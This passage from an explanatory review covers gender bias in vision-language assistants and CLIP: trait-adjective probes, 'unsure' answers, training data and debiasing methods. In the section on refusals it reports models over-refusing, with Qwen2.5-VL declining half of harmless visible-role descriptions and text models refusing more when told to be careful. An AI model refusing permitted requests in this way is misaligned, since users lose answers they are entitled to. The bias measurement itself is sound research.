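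These rates show how many gaps were detectable, but not how large they were. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.20 within each gender, a test with 2,500 pictures of men and 2,500 of women can detect a gap of about two percentage points. An assistant could also reach a rate of 100% by answering "yes" slightly more often for women on every trait, so the directions of the gaps are more informative than the rates.

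The directions of these differences could still reflect either a general tendency to flatter women or traditional gender stereotypes. "Friendly" and "generous" describe communion, and "stubborn" is one of the agentic traits in the US polls, so stereotypes alone may explain the answers. Separating the two explanations requires both masculine and feminine adjectives, with flattering and unflattering ones in each group.

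### Twenty-four masculine and feminine adjectives

The 24 adjectives that the researchers took from Hoyle and colleagues' analysis of books meet this requirement. The table shows which words the assistants consistently gave to one gender:

| Type of word | To women | To men | No consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine, flattering | pleasant, gentle, charming, romantic, chaste, virtuous | none | none |
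| Masculine, flattering | brave, courteous | powerful | rational, responsible, adventurous |
| Feminine, unflattering | none | sullen, weird, notorious, awful | hysterical, haughty |
| Masculine, unflattering | none | brutal, dumb, unfaithful, rebellious, wicked | unjust |

The assistants associated eight words with women, all of them flattering, and ten with men, nine of them unflattering. The four words with the strongest lean toward men were "sullen", "weird", "notorious" and "awful". The books attach all four more to women, so the assistants were not simply following the books' gender typing.

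One sentence in the appendix states that the assistants associate positive adjectives with males. This is a mistake, because the sentence comes right after the list of eight flattering words that the assistants associated with women.

A simple count shows how much more valence mattered than gender typing. Give each word +1 if it went to men, −1 if it went to women and 0 if it had no consistent direction. The averages for the four types are:

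| | Flattering | Unflattering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | −0.17 | +0.83 | +0.33 |
| Feminine | −1.00 | +0.67 | −0.17 |
| Both | −0.58 | +0.75 | |

Unflattering words lean toward men by 1.33 more than flattering words do. Masculine words lean toward men by 0.50 more than feminine words do, so whether a word is flattering has more than twice the effect of whether it is masculine or feminine. The count does not reflect the size of each gap, but the difference is too large to depend on one or two words.

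Chance is a poor explanation for the valence result. Of the 18 words with a consistent direction, nine are flattering. If eight of the 18 were assigned to women at random, all eight would be flattering about once in 4,900 times. Random assignment would also make at least six of the eight feminine about 16% of the time, so the evidence that gender typing matters is much weaker.

Most of the effect of gender typing comes from the flattering words. All six feminine ones went to women, but only two of the six masculine ones did. The researchers suggest that the assistants distinguish between masculine and feminine traits when they are positive. "Powerful" was the only flattering word that went to men, which fits the link between men and agency in CLIP-type models.

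The test of gender typing is less convincing for the unflattering words, because the labels come from old books. Few people today would call "weird", "notorious" or "awful" feminine. "Hysterical" is a much clearer stereotype about women, and the assistants did not consistently assign it to men. The test therefore shows that valence outweighs the gender typing found in the books Hoyle and colleagues analysed, but valence might not outweigh the stereotypes people hold now.

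The assistants' answers also did not track finer differences in valence. "Moody" is less negative than "cruel" in a standard set of human ratings, yet "moody" was among the words that leaned most strongly toward men.

On a separate set of 21 work skills, the assistants only partly followed the traditional stereotype that links agency with men. They associated "lead" and "work under pressure" with men, but "multitask" and "effectively plan" with women, and they did not clearly associate "work independently" with men.

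### A hundred traits without an "unsure" option

In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a larger list of words. They used the 50 most flattering and 50 most unflattering words from a set of human ratings, after removing words for visible states such as "happy" and "angry". They asked about each word in five ways, such as "Does the person look …?" and "Do you think the person is …?", and told most of the assistants to answer only "yes" or "no". The gender comparison used FairFace photographs.

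For each gender, they report the percentage of words for which the mean probability of "yes" was above the average for everyone:

| Assistant | Flattering, women | Flattering, men | Unflattering, women | Unflattering, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 68 | 16 | 0 | 86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 54 | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 54 | 26 | 6 | 62 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 44 | 34 | 0 | 98 |
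| BLIP-2 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 72 |

The paper's description of this measure doesn't match the reported numbers. By that description, a word counts for a gender if that gender is above average with at least one of the five wordings. With equal numbers of men and women, one gender must be above average for each wording unless they tie, so the two percentages should add up to at least 100, but most pairs add up to less. The researchers probably counted only words that leaned toward the same gender with all five wordings. If so, all 50 unflattering words leaned toward men in LLaVA-1.5 with every wording.

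The results for flattering words are less one-sided. Phi-4-multimodal gave 44% of them to women and 34% to men, while BLIP-2 gave more of them to men. BLIP-2 may generally answer "yes" more often for men, since it gave them more words of both kinds. That can't explain the results for the other four assistants, which each gave more flattering words to one gender and more unflattering words to the other.

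Malik and colleagues also calculate an overall bias score that covers gender, race, age and skin tone. All five assistants scored at least 98 out of 100. But a trait counts toward the score if any of its five wordings gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, so even an unbiased assistant would score about 23 if the five tests were independent. The table is better evidence of how the assistants treat men and women.

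### Why men get the unflattering words

The photographs may explain part of the pattern. If the women smile more than the men, an assistant could match "friendly" with smiles and "sullen" with their absence. Smiles changed CLIP's trait scores in a similar way. The study of 22 assistants removed pictures with visible jobs but did not balance facial expressions. Malik and colleagues name facial expression as a limitation of their own test, which kept "friendly" and "unfriendly" on the list.

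Attractiveness could have a similar effect. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) describes a test for a halo effect, which checks whether an assistant chooses the flattering word from pairs such as "confident" and "insecure" more often for attractive faces. If the women in an image collection look more attractive than the men, this effect would appear as a gender gap. In Kolli and colleagues' test with unadorned generated faces, gender had only a small effect on the choice of flattering words.

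A second explanation is that the assistants have learned a human attitude. In 1994 the psychologists Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic described the "women are wonderful" effect, a tendency to judge women more favorably than men. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, explain that the effect can coexist with women's lower status, because being seen as warm rarely brings power. The effect also overlaps with benevolent sexism, a protective attitude that idealizes women and treats them as dependent. This explanation fits the 24 adjectives quite well, since the assistants associated "gentle" and "virtuous" with women and "powerful" with men.

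Sharma and colleagues found the effect in four language models using only text. They took 11,270 accounts of personal conflicts from an internet forum, made four versions of each that differed only in the genders of the writer and the other person, and had the models decide whether the writer was at fault. For GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, changing one person's gender altered 10.7% of the verdicts, and 73% of those changes favored women. The other person's gender mattered most. The odds that GPT-5 mini blamed the writer were 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman instead of a man, and about 35% lower when the writer was a woman.

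Some of these conflicts concern couples, so changing one person's gender can turn a different-sex couple into a same-sex one. But the effect of the other person's gender remained in all four models when the researchers left out romantic relationships. These results make the second explanation more plausible for assistants, which contain language models, although judging blame differs from assigning traits to a face.

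The third explanation is safety training. Developers train most assistants to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, which could make an assistant more reluctant to apply an unflattering word to a woman than to a man. Two studies of text-only models show that later training can shift results toward women. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that the original version of OLMo 7B mentioned women too rarely in most occupations, while its final instruction-tuned version mentioned them too often. In *SPAGBias* (2026), the original Llama 3 8B linked men with every public space tested, while the instruction-tuned version linked some of those spaces with women.

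Other evidence suggests that safety training isn't the whole cause. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared text-only models before and after instruction tuning and found that the ranking of demographic groups by expertise stayed mostly the same. CLIP had no safety training, yet it places flattering words slightly closer to pictures of women and crime words closer to pictures of men. BLIP-2, whose language model had no instruction tuning, gave 72% of the unflattering words to men and none to women.

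Developers trained some of the 22 assistants further on human feedback, but these models did not consistently have fewer gender gaps. LLaVA-1.5-7B had significant gender gaps on 95% of the work skills, compared with 10% for the related LLaVA-RLHF-7B, trained with such feedback. Yet the larger LLaVA-RLHF-13B had gaps on 90% of the personality traits, one of the highest rates.

More than one of these explanations can be true. People who rate a model's answers during training may judge women more favorably, and the model would learn to do the same from their ratings. A stronger test would ask one assistant the same trait questions before and after its safety training, using photographs edited so that the man and the woman have the same expression.

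### What "unsure" does to the score

"Unsure" is the best answer to all of these questions, but 12 of the 22 assistants chose it in less than 15% of cases. Larger models tended to choose it more often, and InternVL2-26B did so in 57% of cases. MobileVLM-1.7B chose it in 47%, probably because it did not follow the prompt well.

An "unsure" answer lowers the probability of "yes":

p(yes) = (1 − u) × q

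Here u is the probability that the assistant answers "unsure", and q is the probability of "yes" when it answers either "yes" or "no". Suppose q is 0.60 for women and 0.50 for men. If the assistant never answers "unsure", the overall probability of "yes" is ten percentage points higher for women. If u is 0.90 for both, it is only one point higher, although the difference in q is still ten points.

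A gap can also arise when the assistant avoids the question more often for one gender. If q is 0.50 for everyone but u is 0.40 for men and 0.60 for women, the probability of "yes" is 0.30 for men and 0.20 for women, a gap of ten percentage points.

Outright refusals have the same effect, and their rates differ between groups. *VISTA* (2026) reports refusal rates for six assistants and five ethnic groups. Four of the assistants refused at most 2.2% of the time. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. If it answered "yes" in 60% of the remaining cases for both groups, the overall share of "yes" answers would be 29.5% for Asian people and 38.8% for Black people, a gap of about nine points due to refusals alone.

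Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 49% and 65% of the time in the same test. In the trait study of 22 assistants, it chose "unsure" in 31% of cases, so a low rate on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

A model that refuses more often may also refuse questions it should answer. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) describes a test that used sensitive descriptions of people, such as "the criminal", and descriptions based on a visible role, such as "the police officer". Qwen2.5-VL refused 82% of the sensitive descriptions, but also 51% of the visible roles. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found that text-only models refuse at different rates depending on which protected trait a prompt mentions. Telling a model to be careful made it refuse more often and worsened its results.

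A model that declines to answer one set of questions may still give stereotypical answers to another. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) reports that instruction-tuned language models often abstained on a bias test called BBQ but leaned toward stereotypes on another, UnQover. Researchers should therefore publish the rate of refusals and "unsure" answers for each gender, along with the share of "yes" among all answers and among only the "yes" and "no" answers.

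### When the picture doesn't show a gender

An experiment with faceless figures shows how a neutral answer can hide an association. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, with no visible sign of the person's gender, and asked four assistants to describe what the person was doing. Three almost always used neutral words such as "the person". The fourth, LLaVA-1.6, called some figures men, including 80% of the delivery drivers.

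The researchers then asked whether the person was male or female "if you had to guess". These are the percentages of pictures for which each assistant answered "male":

| Occupation | Women in this job, US | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
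| Babysitter | 93% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The assistants usually guessed "male" even for hairdressers and babysitters, most of whom are women. Some older models favored male words even when a picture clearly showed a woman. In *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, Malik and Johansson (2023) had models fill in a missing word in sentences about stereotypically female activities. With pictures of women, VisualBERT preferred a male word 81% of the time, compared with 19% for the newer FLAVA.

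Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the vectors that the four assistants use to represent each patch of a picture, which change from layer to layer. They converted these vectors into a form they could compare with words, found the 20 nearest words from a list of male and female terms, and calculated the balance of male to female terms among them. For hairdressers and florists, the balance leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean mostly disappeared or reversed by the last layer. Male associations did not weaken in the same way.

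The original version of Qwen2-VL showed a milder form of this pattern, so instruction tuning seems to have strengthened an existing pattern. The measurements depend on how the researchers converted the vectors, and the researchers did not test other conversions. Removing a gender direction from the middle layers made the assistant answer "female" less often, which suggests that these associations affect the answer.

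This default toward men concerns the person's gender, so it doesn't conflict with the tendency to flatter women. But it shows that a neutral description is weak evidence that an assistant has no associations. Answering "unsure" to every question about honesty or kindness could also be weak evidence of this.

### Examples placed before the question

Users often give an assistant a few worked examples before their question, a technique called in-context learning. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested whether the gender of the people in these examples matters. For six assistants, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, they measured the error rate on pictures of men minus the error rate on pictures of women.

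The examples had a large effect when the assistant had to choose between "his" and "her". Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that showed only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. Captions shifted in the same direction for most of the assistants, but by much less.

The gender of the examples hardly affected answers to ordinary questions about pictures. In the three assistants tested, the gap between men and women differed by at most 1.82 points between sets of examples. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the examples' gender affects bias only when the answer contains gendered words. A "yes" or "no" about a trait contains none, so this effect may not occur in trait probes. But the questions in their test had correct answers, and examples might have more influence on questions that don't, such as whether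 a stranger is honest. So a researcher who adds examples to a trait probe should still balance them by gender and by answer.

### Newer and commercial assistants

Malik and colleagues found that the valence pattern continued into 2025 in two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4-multimodal. There is less evidence on commercial assistants, and it comes mostly from other tasks. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compares the stories that six models write about people in social relationships. All except Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently gave female characters more traits of warmth than of competence. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this too, although it had the weakest gender bias overall.

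On average, the traits of male and female characters differed fairly little in how positive they were. The traditional contrast between warmth and competence was therefore clearer in these stories than any general tendency to describe women more positively. The task may matter as much as the model, because an assistant writing a story can choose any trait for a character, while an adjective probe makes it respond to words like "sullen" and "awful" too.

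Refusals make direct questions less useful for testing commercial models. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes giving the assistant a photograph as information about the user, then asking for something unrelated to the person, such as a story or an explanation of a term. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of these requests, whereas earlier bias tests drew many refusals. In the stories that GPT-4o wrote, some jobs and fields of study still appeared much more often for one gender than the other.

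This method could also work for traits. A researcher could give an assistant photographs of the same person edited to appear as a man and as a woman, ask for a short story about the user, and count how often the assistant describes the main character as "brave", "gentle" or "stubborn". This would work even if the assistant refused to judge a stranger's face, and it would not require access to the model's probabilities.

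## Where the associations come from, what they predict and what reduces them

CLIP and the assistants associate men with crime or unflattering words, and the same associations appear in the web captions from which such models learn. A model's association scores follow those captions fairly closely, but they poorly predict what an assistant built on the model will do. Researchers can reduce the scores, though this often makes the model less accurate.

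### Men and women in the training data

The perceived-gender labels from Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, described earlier, make it possible to count which words appear with people of each perceived gender in LAION-400M. A detection program drew a box around each person. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic labels for such small figures did not reliably match human labels. Their classifier then labeled the rest. It was correct for 97.2% of its own test pictures, and for 95% and 90% of pictures in two other collections.

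About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the pictures with people show both. In most of the others, all the words in the caption appear with a single gender, which gives a model many chances to associate those words with that gender.

The researchers then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. The share of men in the matching pictures was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. If men made up half of the dataset, they would make up about 79% of the pictures with crime words. Among captions that were not neutral, a sentiment-scoring program rated 33% of those for men as negative, compared with 21% of those for women.

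These counts suggest another reason why assistants apply unflattering words to men, since many assistants contain an image encoder trained on web captions. The evidence is indirect, because a caption about a war or a trial counts as negative even if it doesn't describe the character of the man in the picture.

Hamidieh and colleagues had earlier examined LAION-400M captions that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronouns were female in 72.1% of the captions with "maid" and 69.0% of those with "nurse", and male in 74.2% of those with "CEO" and 67.4% of those with "farmer". For "assistant", 56.4% were male.

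The researchers chose these words because CLIP had already shown a stereotype for them, and they don't report the share of male pronouns across all captions. If that share were two-thirds, "farmer" would be no more male than the average caption, and "assistant" would lean toward women. The counts also don't cover character traits.

### How much of the bias the data explain

Girrbach and colleagues compared the data with the models by calculating two scores for each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". The data score is the share of pictures showing women, out of all pictures that have the word in their caption and show only men or only women. The model score is the single-category WEAT effect size for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They then fitted a straight line to predict the model score from the data score.

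The line explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's scores, depending on the pictures used for the test, and fit best with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The researchers also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw up to 100 usable pictures for each word, and calculated the share that showed women. The line explained 63% of the variation in that share for one version and 64% for the other.

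Girrbach and colleagues summarize this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This percentage measures how well the data predict which words lean further toward men or women than others, not how much balanced data would reduce the bias. If a model exactly doubled every imbalance in its captions, the fitted line would explain 100% of the variation, although half of the bias would come from the model. Measuring the effect of balanced data would require training a new model on it.

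The fit was weaker for the 356 words from So-B-IT, which include many adjectives, so the data explain trait words less well than they explain occupations. The researchers suggest that this is because such words often appear in captions that are not about people.

Captions may also carry the bias of an earlier model, because the makers of LAION-400M used OpenAI's CLIP to remove image-caption pairs that scored below 0.3. If two captions described a hero, and CLIP scored the pair with a picture of a man at 0.302 and the pair with a picture of a woman at 0.298, only the man's picture would enter the dataset and be used to train the next model. Such losses are plausible, because *From Global to Local* cites an audit in which CLIP matched images of female astronauts better with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut".

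### More data or different data

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues tested whether larger datasets lead to more human-like impressions of faces. They used 27 CLIP models that combined three designs, three lengths of training and three sizes of dataset, all from the same LAION source. These are some of the average rank correlations that Wolfe and colleagues found between the models' scores and human ratings:

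| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 407 million pairs | 2.32 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Outgoing | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Even models trained on the smallest dataset produced human-like impressions of happiness, which is visible in a face, but not of trustworthiness. Results for "dominant", the word in the table closest to the masculine stereotype, hardly matched human ratings at any dataset size. The number of parameters had no detectable effect. The study measured agreement with human impressions of single faces, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap between men and women.

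*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* found no significant effect of dataset size across its 131 models. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the 26 datasets used to train those models also differ in how their makers chose the pictures. The study also measured a different association, which is how strongly models link groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures.

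Models trained on LAION datasets had average effect sizes 0.33 higher than models trained on CC12M, whose makers replaced people's names with the word "person". The difference was 0.35 for OpenAI's datasets and 0.61 for a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality. The researchers conclude that filtering for accuracy makes social bias worse. However, eight of their 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A stronger association of flowers than insects with pleasantness also raises the average, so the increase is not all social bias.

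*Data Matters Most* compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models and finds that the effect of model size depends on the training data. A larger encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP but increased it in OpenCLIP, and enlarging the LAION dataset from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs increased skew further. Developers therefore can't expect scale alone to remove the associations.

### From embedding scores to search results

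In the title of the 131-model study, "downstream performance" means accuracy on 35 classification and search tasks, not biased behavior. On average, women were closer than men to pleasant items in all four combinations of words and pictures. When the test compared pictures of men and women with words, this advantage was smaller in more accurate models (a correlation of −0.51). This correlation doesn't show whether a biased score leads to biased search results.

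Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) addressed that question directly in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. For each of 1,000 face pictures per group, they scored how much closer the picture was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the picture's 500 best matches from about 20,000 words and averaged how pleasant people find those words. If the score predicts the search results, faces with higher scores should retrieve more pleasant words.

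They did, and tests in the other direction, from texts to pictures, gave similar results. Across 114 analyses with two CLIP models and BLIP-2, the average rank correlation was 0.83. The lowest values included 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men, both with BLIP-2.

A high correlation is to be expected because the score and the search use the same cosines. The researchers respond that the correlations differ between groups, so the link isn't automatic. But each analysis compares items within one group. It shows that a White woman's picture with a pleasant score retrieves pleasant words, but not that a gap between women and men in the score predicts an equally large gap in search results. The words also vary in pleasantness, and nobody had classified them as masculine or feminine.

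### From CLIP to assistants and image generators

The link is much weaker once developers build CLIP into another model. *From Global to Local* compared ten CLIP models chosen for their similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. The researchers turned each one into a small assistant by training a two-layer connector between it and a language model, leaving both models unchanged and using the same data and settings every time. They then measured bias in the assistants' captions and answers.

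None of the 28 correlations between CLIP's bias and an assistant's bias was significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). But with only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the experiment would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about three times in ten. A very strong link is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate one.

The researchers' explanation is that the connectors make the models alike. They calculated the similarity each model assigns to every pair of pictures, then compared these values between models. The average similarity between two models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterward. If all ten feed nearly the same information to the same language model, differences in their original bias would have little effect on its output. The study measured accuracy gaps and gender cues in captions, so results for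 trait questions may differ.

Even an association inside the finished assistant may not reach its answer, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues found with faceless hairdressers.

Image generators give mixed results too. Wolfe and colleagues had three versions of Stable Diffusion draw portraits of people with opposite traits, such as "outgoing" and "shy". A classifier based on human ratings then tried to tell the portraits apart. The table shows F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and equal 1 if there are none:

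| Trait | SDXL-Turbo | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Smart | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Outgoing | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Trustworthy | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

All three generators take their text embeddings from CLIP models, but the traits that each generator draws the way people imagine them differ greatly. A CLIP score for "outgoing" would therefore poorly predict how a particular generator draws outgoing people.

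The clearest practical effect arises when developers grade generated pictures with CLIPScore, as they often do, to measure how well a picture fits its prompt. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports that pictures of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than pictures of female ones for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that draws only male doctors and only female nurses gets a score more than 5% higher than one that draws men and women equally in both jobs. Anyone who picks the generator with the best score would therefore favor the stereotype. This result covers two occupations, but the same would happen with adjectives such as "heroic" or "caring" wherever CLIP scores men and women differently.

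### Taking gender out of the text

A common correction changes only the text embeddings. Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2023. In its simplest form, the program computes embeddings for "a photo of a male person" and "a photo of a female person", subtracts one from the other and rescales the result to length one. This gives a gender direction, v. It then removes from each adjective's embedding, w, whatever part lies along that direction:

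w′ = w − (w · v) v

The new embedding is at right angles to v, so it leans toward neither the male nor the female sentence. The pictures stay as they were, which is why a gap can survive. If D is the average picture of a man minus the average picture of a woman, the word-level difference becomes:

d(w′) = d(w) − (w · v)(v · D)

Suppose "caring" has a word-level difference of −0.020, w · v is −0.15 and v · D is 0.08. The new difference is −0.020 − (−0.15 × 0.08) = −0.008, before the program rescales the embedding to length one. The remaining gap comes from parts of D that the words "male" and "female" don't capture, such as smiles or backgrounds.

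*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) compares this method with newer ones. The figures below are for race, using FairFace, so they are only a rough guide to gender. Accuracy is for ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition:

| Method | MaxSkew, ViT-B/16 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | MaxSkew, ViT-B/32 | Accuracy, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 0.528 | 68.3% | 0.568 | 63.4% |
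| Text-side projection | 0.518 | 67.0% | 0.595 | 61.8% |
| Joint V-L | 0.353 | 68.1% | 0.503 | 63.1% |
| Reward gating | 0.372 | 70.3% | 0.389 | 69.7% |

Text-side projection lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and barely changed the skew in one model, while increasing the skew in the other. Reward gating, the paper's own method, adjusts CLIP while it is in use and reduced skew by about 30% in both models. With ViT-B/32, it also raised accuracy by more than six points, probably because of the adjustment in general, since removing racial bias should hardly help a model recognize objects.

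According to *From Global to Local*, Chuang and colleagues tested their method on FairFace with descriptions written by earlier researchers. Descriptions for such tests avoid words for gender or race and can include traits, as in "a smart person". But the average skew over a mixed list can't show whether the method reduced the contrast between masculine and feminine adjectives.

*BioPro* (2025) adapts projection to a captioning model. It subtracts female from male embeddings in matched pairs, finds the main directions of these differences and removes them from the model's combined picture-and-text embeddings.

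### Taking gender out of the pictures

Other methods correct the picture embeddings. DeAR, which Seth, Hemani and Agarwal introduced in 2023, trains a small module that computes a correction for each picture and adds it to the embedding, so that the result reveals less about the person's gender or race. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, object that such trained corrections need much tuning and often work poorly on new collections. Their own method learns which directions to remove but leaves CLIP itself unchanged:

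1. Train a simple linear classifier to predict gender from the picture embeddings.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses, with the same kind of projection as for text.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat.
4. Find the pictures whose gender another classifier is least sure about, average their embeddings, and add back the part of this average that lies along the removed directions. Every picture gets the same amount, so this step keeps the embeddings in their usual region without restoring gender.

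To check how much information remained, the researchers trained new classifiers on the corrected FairFace embeddings. They compared their method with SFID, an earlier one that replaces the 100 most gender-related of the 512 numbers with neutral values:

| Correction for gender | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
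| One direction removed | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Five directions removed | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| Ten directions removed | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy for gender, so replacing a fifth of the numbers removed almost no gender information. The other numbers carry the same information. Removing ten directions chosen for gender brought gender accuracy close to guessing and left the information about race and age intact. But when Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions chosen for age, gender accuracy fell to 55.5%, lower than after removing the ten chosen for gender. A correction for one attribute can therefore also remove information about another.

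They report an average improvement of 18.5% on four fairness measures across classification, search and image generation, with little loss of accuracy compared with the best earlier method. None of these tasks separates masculine from feminine adjectives.

For an adjective probe, removing one well-chosen direction would be enough to get a perfect score. If u is D rescaled to length one, and the program removes u from every picture, the word-level difference of any word becomes:

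w · (D − (D · u) u) = 0

The average pictures of men and women are now identical, so before rescaling no adjective can match one better than the other. The classifier's first direction differs from u because it is chosen to tell individual faces apart, so removing it left most of the gender information in place.

This perfect score would mean less than it seems, because "boyish" and even "man" would also show no gap, so a search for pictures of men would work badly. With other photographs, where women smile more or stand in kitchens, D would point in a different direction and the gap could return. The top search results could still favor one gender if scores vary more for one gender than for the other. Developers who use such a correction should therefore test it on new pictures and switch it off for searches that name a gender.

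### Training assistants to answer evenly

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, the study of 22 assistants, also tests corrections on five of them. This is the best evidence on character traits, because the researchers measured the same kind of trait questions before and after. In the study's main method, training reduces the following loss:

loss = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

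The loss is zero when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 50%, whoever is in the picture. The researchers trained the model on half of the traits, work skills and occupations and tested it on the other half, with different wordings and pictures. They either adjusted all the parameters of the language model or used LoRA, which leaves those parameters fixed and trains small additions to them.

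They compared both versions with three alternatives: adding an instruction not to judge people by their looks, training a short prefix for the prompt, and deleting the parameters most involved in the bias. The first three columns give the share of test items with a significant gender gap, averaged over the five assistants. The last three give the change in score on general tests of picture understanding:

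| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | | | |
| Written instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% | −4% |
| Trained prefix | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Deleting 10% of parameters | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% | −19% |
| Training all parameters | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% | −14% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% | −5% |

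The trained prefix removed the most bias but ruined the assistants for other purposes. The researchers recommend fine-tuning, either of all parameters or with LoRA. The stronger version still left a significant gap in more than a third of the traits, and it lowered scores on the three general tests by between 14% and 24%. On a fourth test, MMMU, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.31, but 0.26 is about what guessing would score on four-option questions.

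The effect of fine-tuning varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In InternVL2-8B, it halved the share of traits with a gap and almost eliminated the gaps for skills and occupations. But fine-tuning increased the bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had the least bias of the five models at the start.

The loss also penalizes the best answer, "unsure", as much as a baseless "yes". Its target is a probability of 0.5 each for "yes" and "no", so an assistant that answers "unsure" with certainty has a loss of |0 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5| = 1, the same as one that answers "yes" with certainty. The researchers chose this target because the assistants rarely answered "unsure" before training. In their examples "unsure" became more likely anyway, probably because training shuffled the order of the options and so evened out the probabilities of the letters A, B and C. A loss that rewards "unsure"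 for questions about character, and a definite answer for questions about visible facts, would be closer to what users need.

### Whether a correction carries over

The fine-tuned assistants improved on traits they had not seen in training, so lowering the score on one list of traits can also lower it on another. But all 20 traits came from the same source, and the test pictures came from the same collections. The researchers don't report retesting the assistants on the 24 masculine and feminine adjectives after fine-tuning. That test would have shown whether fine-tuning reduces the preference for describing women in flattering terms, the gender stereotype, or both.

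Gender corrections to CLIP can depend heavily on the pictures used to fit them. Zhao and colleagues looked for the 100 numbers in CLIP's embedding that best predict gender, once with FairFace and once with FACET, whose pictures show more than faces. The two sets shared only 40 numbers, compared with about 20 expected by chance, so a correction fitted to FairFace would change many numbers that aren't among the best predictors for FACET.

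The ranking of models is just as unstable. *From Global to Local* compared 29 CLIP models on a whole collection and on groups of similar pictures within it. For gender bias, the rank correlation between the whole collection and a group was 0.59 for watermarked photographs, but −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for pictures with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest bias on the guitar pictures. A developer who picks a model for its low overall bias may get one of the most biased models for a particular use.

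Correcting for gender bias can also shift other associations. DebiasCLIP adds a short trained prefix to its text queries, intended to make a person's gender harder to infer from similarity scores. Of the four models that Hamidieh and colleagues tested, it had the highest racial bias despite its low gender bias. The original CLIP matched "ambitious" and "rich" most strongly with East Asian people. DebiasCLIP associated both words more strongly with White people and less strongly with Southeast Asian people than CLIP did. The two models also differ in design, so a firmer test would apply the correction to an otherwise identical model and score every adjective for each combination of gender and race.
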